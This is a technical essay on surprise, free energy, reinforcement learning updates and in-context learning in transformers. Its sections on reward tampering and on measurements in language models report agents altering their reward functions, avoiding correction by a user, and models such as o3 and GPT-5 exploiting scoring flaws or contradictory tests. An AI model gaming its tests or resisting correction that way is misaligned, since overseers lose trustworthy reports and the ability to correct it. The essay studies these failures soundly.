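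The exact rule needs more memory with every observation, because each one adds another possible moment of change that the system has to store. Liakoni and colleagues used simulations to test approximations that need less memory. In the first task, the algorithms tracked the mean of a noisy signal under 30 combinations of noise and change probability. An algorithm that kept 20 candidate histories had an average squared error at most 0.033 above the exact solution's, compared with 0.061 for an established method with the same amount of memory. The established method did better on a second task, with five categories to predict. A predictor with a fixed learning rate could not both react quickly after a change and settle to an accurate estimate later.

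In these simulations, most of the algorithms had the correct description of how the source changes. When the noise was low and changes came much more often than the algorithms assumed, all of them deteriorated sharply. Faraji and colleagues had proposed a rule that needs no such description. It combines the likelihood of the new datum with the old belief,

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\propto\; \Pr(o\mid\theta)^{\gamma}\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)^{1-\gamma}$$

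and raises γ as the confidence-corrected surprise rises. At γ = 0 the system ignores the datum. At γ = 1 it makes the datum as unsurprising as possible should it happen again, but does so by discarding everything it learned earlier.

They tried this rule in a simulated maze of 16 rooms that switched between two layouts without warning. An ordinary Bayesian learner, built for a single layout, learned an average of the two that matched neither. The surprise-driven rule reached a low error in under 1,000 steps, about ten times faster than a learner built for two layouts, though that learner was more accurate in the long run. In Liakoni and colleagues' comparison, the rule did well immediately after a change and poorly later, because its belief never becomes very narrow. Gerstner is an author of both papers, so the comparison was not independent.

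Surprise should sometimes slow learning down. If a sensor occasionally produces a meaningless reading, an improbable observation is more likely to be one of those than a sign of lasting change. Liakoni and colleagues report that the same Bayes factor then governs a choice between integrating the observation and ignoring it. A high surprise leads to a large update in one world and almost none in the other, and the update rule has to contain an assumption about which world the system is in. (Some engineers use surprise more simply, as a switch. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, describes an image classifier that stores an example only when surprise is high.)

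Nobody yet knows which kind of surprise the brain responds to. Pupils widen and brain signals change after unexpected events, but the earlier experiments gave subjects no useful initial expectation, and without one, Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise always increase and decrease together. Liakoni and colleagues propose looking at observations that are equally probable under the initial and current beliefs. The Bayes factor surprise is then 1 however rare the observation is, while Shannon surprise grows with its rarity. They have shown in simulation that the test could work, but have not run it on people.

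### Free energy as an upper bound

Computing surprise is often impractical. A camera image could have an enormous number of causes, and its exact probability is a sum over all of them. Variational free energy replaces that sum with something easier. Let z be the hidden cause of an observation o, and let b(z) be any belief about the cause, however crude. The free energy is

$$F = \sum_z b(z)\log\frac{b(z)}{\Pr(o,z)} \;=\; -\log \Pr(o) \;+\; D\big(b(z)\,\|\,\Pr(z\mid o)\big)$$

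The divergence can't be negative, so F is never below the surprise, and the two are equal when b is the correct Bayesian belief about the cause. A system that lowers F therefore lowers an upper bound on its surprise.

For example, a bag contains a fair coin and a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. The probability of heads was 0.7, so the surprise is 0.515 bits. A system that still considers both coins equally likely has a free energy of 0.576 bits. If it applies Bayes' rule and raises the probability it assigns to the biased coin to 0.643, the free energy falls to 0.515 bits, the minimum for this model and observation. To lower it further, the system has to change the probabilities in its model or what it observes.

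Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a general theory of living things on this bound. An organism survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions stay within narrow limits. Leaving those limits is surprising under a model that gives high probability to staying within them. Friston's free energy principle holds that organisms keep their free energy low, either by revising their model of the world or by changing their surroundings to match it.

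The second method need not involve learning. Suppose a model predicts a room's temperature with a bell curve that has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of one degree. A reading of 18 is then 2.9 bits more surprising than a reading of 20. A thermostat that heats the room back to 20 degrees removes those 2.9 bits, but its response to 18 degrees stays the same. Low surprise is therefore not evidence that a system has learned.

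### The dispute over the free energy principle

No one disputes that free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but some dispute the stronger claim that any physical system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were carrying out Bayesian inference about its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of boundary states such that, once their values are known, the inside and the outside of the system carry no further information about each other. For an animal, the blanket would consist of its sensory states and its actions.

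Biehl, Pollock and Kanai published the first detailed mathematical criticism, *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, in 2020. They showed that different papers had defined the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and gave a counterexample to the original theorem as written. They also showed that where the theorem does hold, the system's supposed belief about the outside equals the true conditional probability. They concluded that calling this inference needs more justification, but did not reject the general idea. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021 that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and used it to clarify when the inference is exact and when it is approximate.

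Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest case they could, in which a few variables influence each other linearly and random noise disturbs them. They found that the required blanket exists only for a narrow range of settings, and that those settings exclude the usual asymmetry between perceiving and acting. They also objected to a central step in the argument, which treats the average internal state for a given sensory reading as if it moved the way the internal states move on average. This fails when the internal state depends on earlier readings, as it does in any system with memory.

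Defenders conceded part of this. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) called the derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle, and accepted that its usual version is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time, rather than states at a moment, would restore its explanatory power. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that Aguilera and colleagues had identified a real ambiguity, but argued that Aguilera's group had misinterpreted how surprise and free energy relate near their minima. A third comment, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), worked out when a system whose parts have few direct connections has a Markov blanket, if its long-run states follow a bell curve.

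*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy in noisy permutation* (2026) describes the objections to the free energy principle's generality as still under debate, and points out that a system's surprise can equal its optimised free energy without the system performing any Bayesian inference. This makes it hard to use the principle to identify learning systems, because the equation for F holds for a thermostat as well as for a brain. Friston said in a 2018 interview that the principle, like the principle of stationary action in physics, can't be falsified. Experiments can test specific hypotheses about how a brain carries out inference.

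### The dark room

Real animals explore, play and look for food, but an animal that minimises surprise should, it seems, stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would be unexpected. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), arguing that it confuses the entropy of the signals with surprise relative to the animal's model. The signals in a dark room have zero entropy, but an animal that expects light and food would still be surprised there, because its model diverges greatly from what it finds.

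The answer fails if the animal can learn to expect darkness. Suppose its model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 at each moment, and that outside the room it is dark a tenth of the time. Outside, the animal's surprise averages 0.469 bits per step, or 47 bits over 100 steps. In the room, if the model stays fixed, surprise is 3.32 bits per step, or 332 bits over 100 steps. But if the animal updates as the coin predictor does, starting from one count for darkness and nine for light, its surprise in the room falls with every step. The first 100 steps then total 42 bits, less than staying outside, and each later step adds almost nothing. The answer therefore needs an expectation that experience can't revise. Friston and his co-authors can appeal to evolution for it, since animals that got used to starving left no descendants.

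An expectation that no evidence can change works much like a desire. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that answers of this kind rob the theory of its explanatory power. If a theorist may explain eating by an expectation of food and exploring by an expectation of novelty, a matching expectation is available for any behaviour at all. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in the same year that organisms have built-in optimistic expectations about their own survival. That is plausible for body temperature. It is less so for behaviour in general, because people also expect bad outcomes and work to prevent them, so what they predict and what they want must differ somewhere. (Whether every reward can be restated as an expectation is a further question.)

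The opposite intuition is that a system without surprise must understand its surroundings well. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for deterministic robots in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*. They call a robot surpriseless if each internal state always occurs with the same sensor reading. If the robot and its environment together can get from any combined state to any other, the robot is surpriseless exactly when its internal structure mirrors the environment. This means that matching internal and external states give the same reading and still match after any action.

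However, the system's internal states reflect only what its sensors can detect. In a large building where every room is dark, a robot with a single internal state that predicts "dark" satisfies the theorem, even though it has no map of the building.

Surprise minimisation leads to more interesting behaviour when doing nothing isn't safe. Glen Berseth and colleagues showed this in *SMiRL* (2019), with agents that learned to act in video games and physical simulations. At each step, the agent fits a simple probability model to the situations it has met so far in the current game. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the next situation, which is the negative of its surprise. In the falling-block game Tetris, the model gives each square of the board its own probability of being filled. If a square has been filled in one frame out of 20, the surprise is 0.07 bits when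 it is empty and 4.3 bits when it is filled. Blocks pile up if the player does nothing, so the agent learned to clear rows and keep the board familiar, even though it received no points for this. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated human body from falling.

These agents did not need an innate expectation of light or food, because passivity in their worlds led to unfamiliar situations. In a quiet, stable world, the same reward would favour staying still. The experiments therefore answer the dark-room objection only for dangerous environments.

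Another option is to seek out the right kind of surprise. Shannon surprise would be a poor target, because an agent seeking it could watch a fair coin for ever. Bayesian surprise fades both in a dark room and in front of a fair coin, once the agent has learned what there is to learn. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 internally generated rewards for an agent that had to choose which of several signals to observe. Some signals drifted, some were easy to predict, and some were pure noise. Rewards based on the amount of learning, including Bayesian surprise and the change in a predictor's weights, led to sensible choices, but only when each predictor slowed its own learning where it could make no progress. A predictor with a constant learning rate keeps changing its weights in response to noise, so an agent rewarded for those changes would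 be rewarded even when the predictor was learning nothing.

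## Changes that raise reward

Once a coin has landed, a predictor can work out how surprised it would have been with any other estimate. A system that learns from reward usually can't work out what reward another action would have brought. If a robot turns left and receives a reward of 3, it can't tell from that number whether turning right would have brought 2 or 20. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of the reward a critic rather than a teacher, because it scores what the system did without showing what the system should have done.

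The critic can be inside the body. Food is outside the animal, but the signal that marks it as good comes from the animal's own nervous system. Barto therefore prefers the term "reward signal" for the number and treats the learner as one component of an animal or robot. Something can also raise the signal without providing food.

### Why a learner has to explore

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a problem with a single unknown. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the learner doesn't know which until it tries action 2 once. All the other actions give slightly less than 1.

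Suppose the learner believes with probability p that action 2 is the good one, and L rounds remain. Trying it gains an extra 1 in each of L rounds with probability p, and costs 3 once (−2 in place of 1) with probability 1 − p. The try is worthwhile on average when

$$pL > 3(1-p)$$

With p at 0.1, trying action 2 raises the expected total reward if there are at least 28 rounds. A learner that always takes the action with the highest expected reward for the current round never tries action 2 unless p is above 0.75. If action 2 is the good one, that learner loses 1 per round forever and can't detect the mistake from the rewards it receives.

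In larger problems nobody can calculate the exact value of exploring, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each step. A substitute that needs little computation is to act at random now and then. With 100 actions and a random choice in one round out of ten, the learner tries action 2 about once in 1,000 rounds. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the learner draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. If p is 1/2, it tries action 2 within two rounds on average.

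### The temporal-difference update

Many rewards arrive long after the action that earned them. A learner can deal with the delay by estimating, for each state of its surroundings, how much reward will follow. The return from time t is the sum of later rewards, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

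The value of a state s is the average return from it. Taking averages on both sides of the equation shows that the value of s must equal the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′. A learner knows neither average, but after one step it has a sample of the reward and its own estimate V(s′). It can compare these with its old estimate V(s):

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

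This is the temporal-difference update, where δ is the prediction error and α is the step size. It takes in the state just left, the reward and the state reached, and changes one number, the estimate for the state just left. That estimate rises if things went better than expected and falls if they went worse.

Suppose a state's estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and no later reward can follow. With a step size of 0.1, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Suppose another state, with an estimate of 0.2, leads to this one without any reward. With γ = 0.9, its error is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.295, and its estimate rises to about 0.23. The second update passes part of the first state's increase back to the state before it, although it involves no reward. As Barto puts it, an increase in predicted return acts as a reward itself.

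### Q-learning and the policy gradient

Values of states don't determine what to do unless the learner also knows where each action leads. Q-learning avoids this problem by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of a state and an action. The best achievable return after taking a in s consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the best action afterwards, so the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

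Each Q-learning update uses the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It changes only the entry for that state and action, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose that entry is 0.5, the reward is zero, and the estimates in the next state are 0.3 for "left" and 0.8 for "right". With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the target is 0.72 and the entry rises to 0.522, even if the learner then explores by going left. A related method, SARSA, uses the action the learner actually takes next. After a step to the left, its target would be 0.27 and the entry would fall to 0.477. For finite tables of estimates, mathematicians have proved that Q-learning converges under certain conditions on exploration and step size.

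A third approach adjusts the system's choice of actions directly. Let π_θ(a) be the probability of action a when the adjustable numbers are θ, and let R(a) be the average return that follows. Since the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, the slope of the expected return J is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

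The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the system itself takes, so a single action and its return provide a fair sample of it. The policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where b is a baseline, usually the return the system expects. The inputs are the action taken and the return that followed. The numbers θ change so that the action becomes more probable if the return beat the baseline, and less probable if it fell short.

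For example, a system goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and w starts at zero. It goes left and receives a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, w rises to 0.125 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.531. A reward of zero would have lowered p to 0.469. This update is the gradient step that a predictor uses to reduce its surprise, with the system's own action as the outcome, multiplied by (R − b). The baseline leaves the average step unchanged, because the slopes of log π average to zero over the system's actions, but it removes much of the noise. Without it, if left gave a reward of 10 and right gave 11, either action would become more probable each time the system took it, and the advantage of going right would show only over many trials.

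### Dopamine and prediction error

Barto notes that some of these algorithms behave much like the brain cells that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued this in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Schultz's group had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, an unexpected drop produced a short burst of firing. After the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst followed the signal instead of the juice. If the signal came but the juice did not, firing fell below its resting rate around the time the juice was due.

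The temporal-difference error has the same pattern. With a reward of 1 and no discount, the error is 1 for unexpected juice. Once the signal has a value of 1, the error is 1 at the unexpected signal, 0 at the expected juice, and −1 when the juice does not arrive. A neuron that responded only to reward would have kept firing at the expected juice.

These recordings couldn't show that the bursts cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013 with a version of Kamin's experiment, in which an animal that already responds to one signal learns nothing about a second signal added to the first. The rats did learn about the second signal when the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, so an artificial error was enough to cause learning.

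Will Dabney and colleagues revised the theory in 2020. If all dopamine neurons signaled errors relative to the same average, they should all switch from firing less to firing more at the same size of reward. In mice that received rewards of varying size, the switching point differed from cell to cell. The proposed explanation changes the update slightly, by scaling positive and negative errors differently. If a learner takes steps three times as large after positive errors as after negative ones, and the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its estimate settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5. A population of cells with different ratios would represent the whole range of likely rewards.

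In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues raised a more basic challenge. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that each drop released more dopamine as the mice gained experience. They had expected a prediction error to shrink or stay level. They proposed that animals work backwards from a meaningful event to its likely causes, and that dopamine marks the events worth explaining. Defenders of the older account reply that temporal-difference models can reproduce much of the disputed data if they describe the task in more detail. It is well established that the dopamine burst moves from the juice to the signal, but how to interpret this is still open.

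### Turning rewards into probabilities

Reward and surprise look like different goals, since a pleasant surprise is still a surprise. Yet a simple formula translates one into the other. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to the model of the world a yes-or-no variable for each step, O_t, which stands for "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to

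$$\Pr(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{\,r(s_t,a_t)}$$

Probabilities can't exceed one, so the rewards must not be positive. A designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. The surprise at O_t = 1, in natural logarithms, is −r. Choosing actions becomes a problem of inferring which actions the system probably took, given that every step was optimal. If each action has only one possible result, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two routes with totals of −1 and −3 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

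An ordinary reward maximiser would take the better route every time. The inference version maximises something else, namely expected reward plus the entropy of the policy:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big]$$

The difference shrinks as the rewards grow. Multiplying both totals by ten raises the odds from about 7 to 1 to nearly 500 million to 1.

Chance causes a worse problem. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −1, and a gamble gives either 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble's average reward is −5, but its probability of being "optimal" is about 0.5, compared with only 0.37 for the safe action, so the inference favours the gamble. This happens because the inference starts from the assumption that all went well, which rules out the bad outcome. Levine's remedy is to keep the system's beliefs about how the world responds fixed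 during the inference. The gamble is then judged by its average reward of −5, and the probability of choosing it drops to about 2 per cent.

O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the resulting probabilities do not represent the learner's real uncertainty about which action is best. Suppose their problem with one unknown action has 100 actions, and action 2 has a 50 per cent chance of being the best. Its expected reward is then zero, so a learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward tries action 2 only about once in 270 rounds. The translation into probabilities doesn't remove the need to explore, and O'Donoghue and colleagues had to modify it to get an algorithm that provably explores well.

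### Policies as expectations

Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, propose a more radical translation that does without reward. They assume that an agent is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a constant over a long period. The value of a state is then the logarithm of that share, which is the state's negative surprise. A policy becomes a belief about how one state follows another, and the agent acts to correct any departure from that belief. Since an agent has access only to its senses, they also assume that sensory signals correspond one-to-one with states of the world and are equally sensitive to all of them.

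This reverses the usual order of explanation. In reinforcement learning, an agent goes to a state because it is valuable, whereas for Friston and Ao, valuable states are just the ones the agent frequents. Read literally, this implies that a prisoner values his cell because he is usually in it. They could reply that the distribution describes a kind of organism rather than one individual, but then it is little help in explaining what the prisoner is trying to do.

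In Friston and Ao's demonstration, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a spot high on one slope, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. The car's internal model includes a cost function that is low only near the target, and an expectation of speeding up wherever the cost is high. By fulfilling that expectation, the car backs away from the target, gains momentum and gets there. Unlike the methods above, it never learns a value function. But the cost function, which Friston and Ao wrote in, picks out the target just as a reward would. They say that evolution or engineering supplies such functions to agents. Similarly, *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this approach, known as active inference, as needing no explicit reward function, but its model contains a distribution over preferred future observations.

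Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the two translations term by term. Levine's version keeps an honest model of the world and attaches the goal as an extra variable. Active inference builds the goal into the model, which then predicts the outcomes that the agent prefers. They found two resulting differences in what the systems optimise:

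- Active inference includes a term for information gain, so the agent favours actions that will teach it something about hidden states. Control as inference has no such term and explores only by acting at random.
- When the agent can't see the whole state of the world, control as inference favours states that produce unambiguous observations. Active inference lacks this term.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) traces the two differences to separate causes. The information gain comes from the quantity that active inference minimises, and only the missing ambiguity term comes from encoding goals as predictions. The approaches therefore differ partly by choice, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from ordinary optimal control.

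For any finite set of outcomes, anyone can turn rewards into expectations by defining

$$\tilde{p}(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}$$

If juice is worth 1 and water 0, the "expected" probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and water is 1.44 bits more surprising than juice. An agent that minimises this surprise seeks juice. As in the dark room, this works only if experience can't revise the expectation, which then serves as a reward function. Sun and Firestone's objection also applies here, because the recipe works for every reward function and so by itself only relabels preferences. It becomes informative when it adds something a bare reward lacks, such as the information-gain term, which predicts that an agent will give up some reward to learn about its surroundings.

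### Tampering with the reward

A reward can direct learning well and still lead to the wrong behaviour. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it collects can raise its total by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the dust again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward a system observes from the reward its designers intended. The robot games its reward function, which works as written. Tampering, in their terms, means inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, whether through the function, the feedback that trains it or the information it receives. In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner that comes close to tampering, rats could press a switch to stimulate a reward area of their own brain through an electrode. They kept pressing it and neglected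 food and sleep.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers intend a score of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects this. Another square flips the sign of the score for rocks, and a fourth does the same for diamonds. A standard reward maximiser does best by making both scores positive and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

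An agent can behave this way even if its learning algorithm works correctly. It can affect the reward function, and the changed function produces more reward, so a capable maximiser has a reason to change it. One remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that changing the later function earns it nothing directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this for programs that can rewrite their own code. But the result depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that its later self will follow the later function, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the scores, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

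Which of these cases occurs may depend on the update rule. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA lead to the first kind of planning and Q-learning to the second. SARSA's update uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one taken under a changed reward function, whereas Q-learning's uses the action with the highest current estimated value.

Another remedy treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying them, and in the grid world it visits the user as early as possible. This works only if the designer correctly specifies how corrections relate to what the user wants. Otherwise, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also seek more information than the user wants to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it could forcefully interrogate the user.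 All these results concern what an ideal planner would have reason to do, and they rest on assumptions about cause and effect that real systems may violate.

### Learners that change their own inputs

A system can also raise its score by changing the data it will meet. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or make its readers more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when learners change their data in this way. The incentive to do so can exist without affecting behaviour, because many update rules account only for the present step. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and built two small tests to find which training methods reveal it.

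In the prediction test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If the variance of that other number is 1, the trick costs about 0.25 in squared error and saves 1. The second test is a game against the learner's own previous move, with these rewards:

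| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows that the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

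Ordinary gradient learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. The score stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. Selection favours learners that have done well, including those that happened to make their own future easier. Shorter intervals and larger populations made failures more frequent.

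Even without this outer loop, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in those runs. The cause was a correlation in its data, not planning ahead, since its discount was zero. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −1/2. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

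Moving the learners between copies of the environment reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, because a different learner then benefited from each investment. Cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Krueger and colleagues had built the influence of articles on readers into the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly real recommenders change people, but it shows that the same score can reward different behaviour when the training method changes.

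### Measurements in language models

Developers now train language models with reward on programming tasks, where an automatic test often supplies the score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. The rate was below 1 per cent on a larger and more varied set of tasks. METR pointed out that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

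Such counts depend on a judge who decides which solutions were illegitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, avoids most of this difficulty by altering the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. Any solution that passes must therefore violate the instructions. On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks.

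Both studies observed finished models, so they measured a tendency that training may have produced, not the training itself. The rates are also for models from 2025, and those of later models may be higher or lower. In *ImpossibleBench*, the rate of cheating fell to nearly zero when Zhong and his co-authors hid the tests from the models.

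## Which parts of the system get rewritten

Surprise and reward give a change its direction, but a designer also has to choose which parts of the system can change. In the coin predictor, only the two counts change, and the instruction to add one stays the same for as long as the program exists. Larger systems have more layers. In a chatbot, the record of the conversation changes with every word, the network's weights change when the developer trains it again, and the training procedure changes when an engineer rewrites it. Abel and colleagues put all of these into one state, but their speeds are very different:

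| Part | What triggers a change | How long the change lasts | What stays fixed above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Each new input | Until the conversation ends | All the weights |
| Fast weights | Each new input or small batch of inputs | Usually until the current text ends | Their starting values and the rule that changes them |
| Ordinary weights | A training step | Until later training overwrites it | The training procedure |
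| Update rule | Each new input, in the few systems that can adjust it | Usually until the current text ends | The formula that contains the adjustable parts |
| Program code | A proposed edit | Until another edit replaces it | The test that edits have to pass |
| Acceptance rule | A decision by the developers, or by the system if it has access | Until the next such decision | Nothing, unless the developers add a further test |

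### Learning within one conversation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which a step called attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. It compares the current query with all the keys so far and returns an average of the values, in which the closest matches count most:

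$$y = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

The stored keys and values are the model's working memory, and they make in-context learning possible. If a user lists some invented words with their translations, the model can often translate a sentence that uses them, even though none of its weights have changed.

Some designers leave out the exponentials and the division, which gives linear attention. The output is then the sum of v_j(k_j·q), and the whole working memory fits into one matrix:

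$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = M_t\, q_t$$

The numbers in M are activations, which the network computes as it runs, but M acts on the query exactly as a weight matrix would.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) shows that this matrix can match the result of a training step. Suppose the context gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output for 3. A separate learner could fit y = wx by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. Half the squared error has a slope of −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10 there, so a step of size 0.2 gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6. Linear attention with the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and 3 as the query returns 2·(1·3) + 4·(2·3) = 30, and scaling by 0.2 also gives 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on many such problems, the models came very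 close to this construction.

A single layer of ordinary attention can't do the same. Its output is an average of the stored values, so it can't fall outside their range, and with these keys and values the layer outputs 3.9. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary attention as a regression method that stores every example and averages the nearby ones, with no gradient step. However, a full-size model stacks many attention layers with other computations in between, so the whole model's behaviour can't be inferred from that of one layer.

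The evidence from larger models is mixed. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with real gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They reported in 2023 that the order of the examples affected the two differently, and that the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues made a more general claim that doesn't depend on gradient descent. Let a be the output of attention for a question alone, a′ its output when a context comes first, and W the next weight matrix. Then

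$$W a' = \left(W + \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right) a$$

The context therefore has the same effect as a change to W. This is true in a network of any size, even when the context is useless, and the implied change to W differs from one question to the next. The identity shows that activations can stand in for updated weights, but it does not show that the update is useful. Dherin and colleagues tested its usefulness only on small models that learned linear functions.

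### Fast weights and the Titans memory

Ordinary attention keeps every token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention uses a matrix of fixed size, but because the network only adds to it, the stored items start to interfere with each other in a long text. A network can instead have a few fast weights, which change while it is in use, and update them with a better rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in the early 1990s.

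Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a small neural network as the memory. Two fixed matrices turn each token x_t into a key and a value, and the memory M should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is

$$\ell(M; x_t) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

They use the gradient of this error at the memory's current weights, written g_t below, as the surprise signal. That differs from surprise in the sense of a negative log probability, but the two are related. If the memory's output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the squared error is the negative log probability of the value, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The full update has two lines:

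$$S_t = -\theta_t\, g_t + \eta_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = S_t + (1-\alpha_t)\, M_{t-1}$$

The step size θ determines how much the new token changes the memory. The momentum term ηS carries over part of the previous change, and α is the share of the old memory that the network erases. θ, η and α all depend on the current token, so the network can, for example, clear its memory when the topic changes.

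A memory with a single weight shows how the terms interact. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the key and value are always 1, with θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The first gradient is −2, so S is 0.5 and the weight becomes 0.5. The second gradient is −1, but half of the previous S carries over, so S is 0.5 again and the weight becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95. Without momentum and forgetting, the weight would have reached 0.75. With them, it overshoots the target of 1 on the third step, reaching 1.13.

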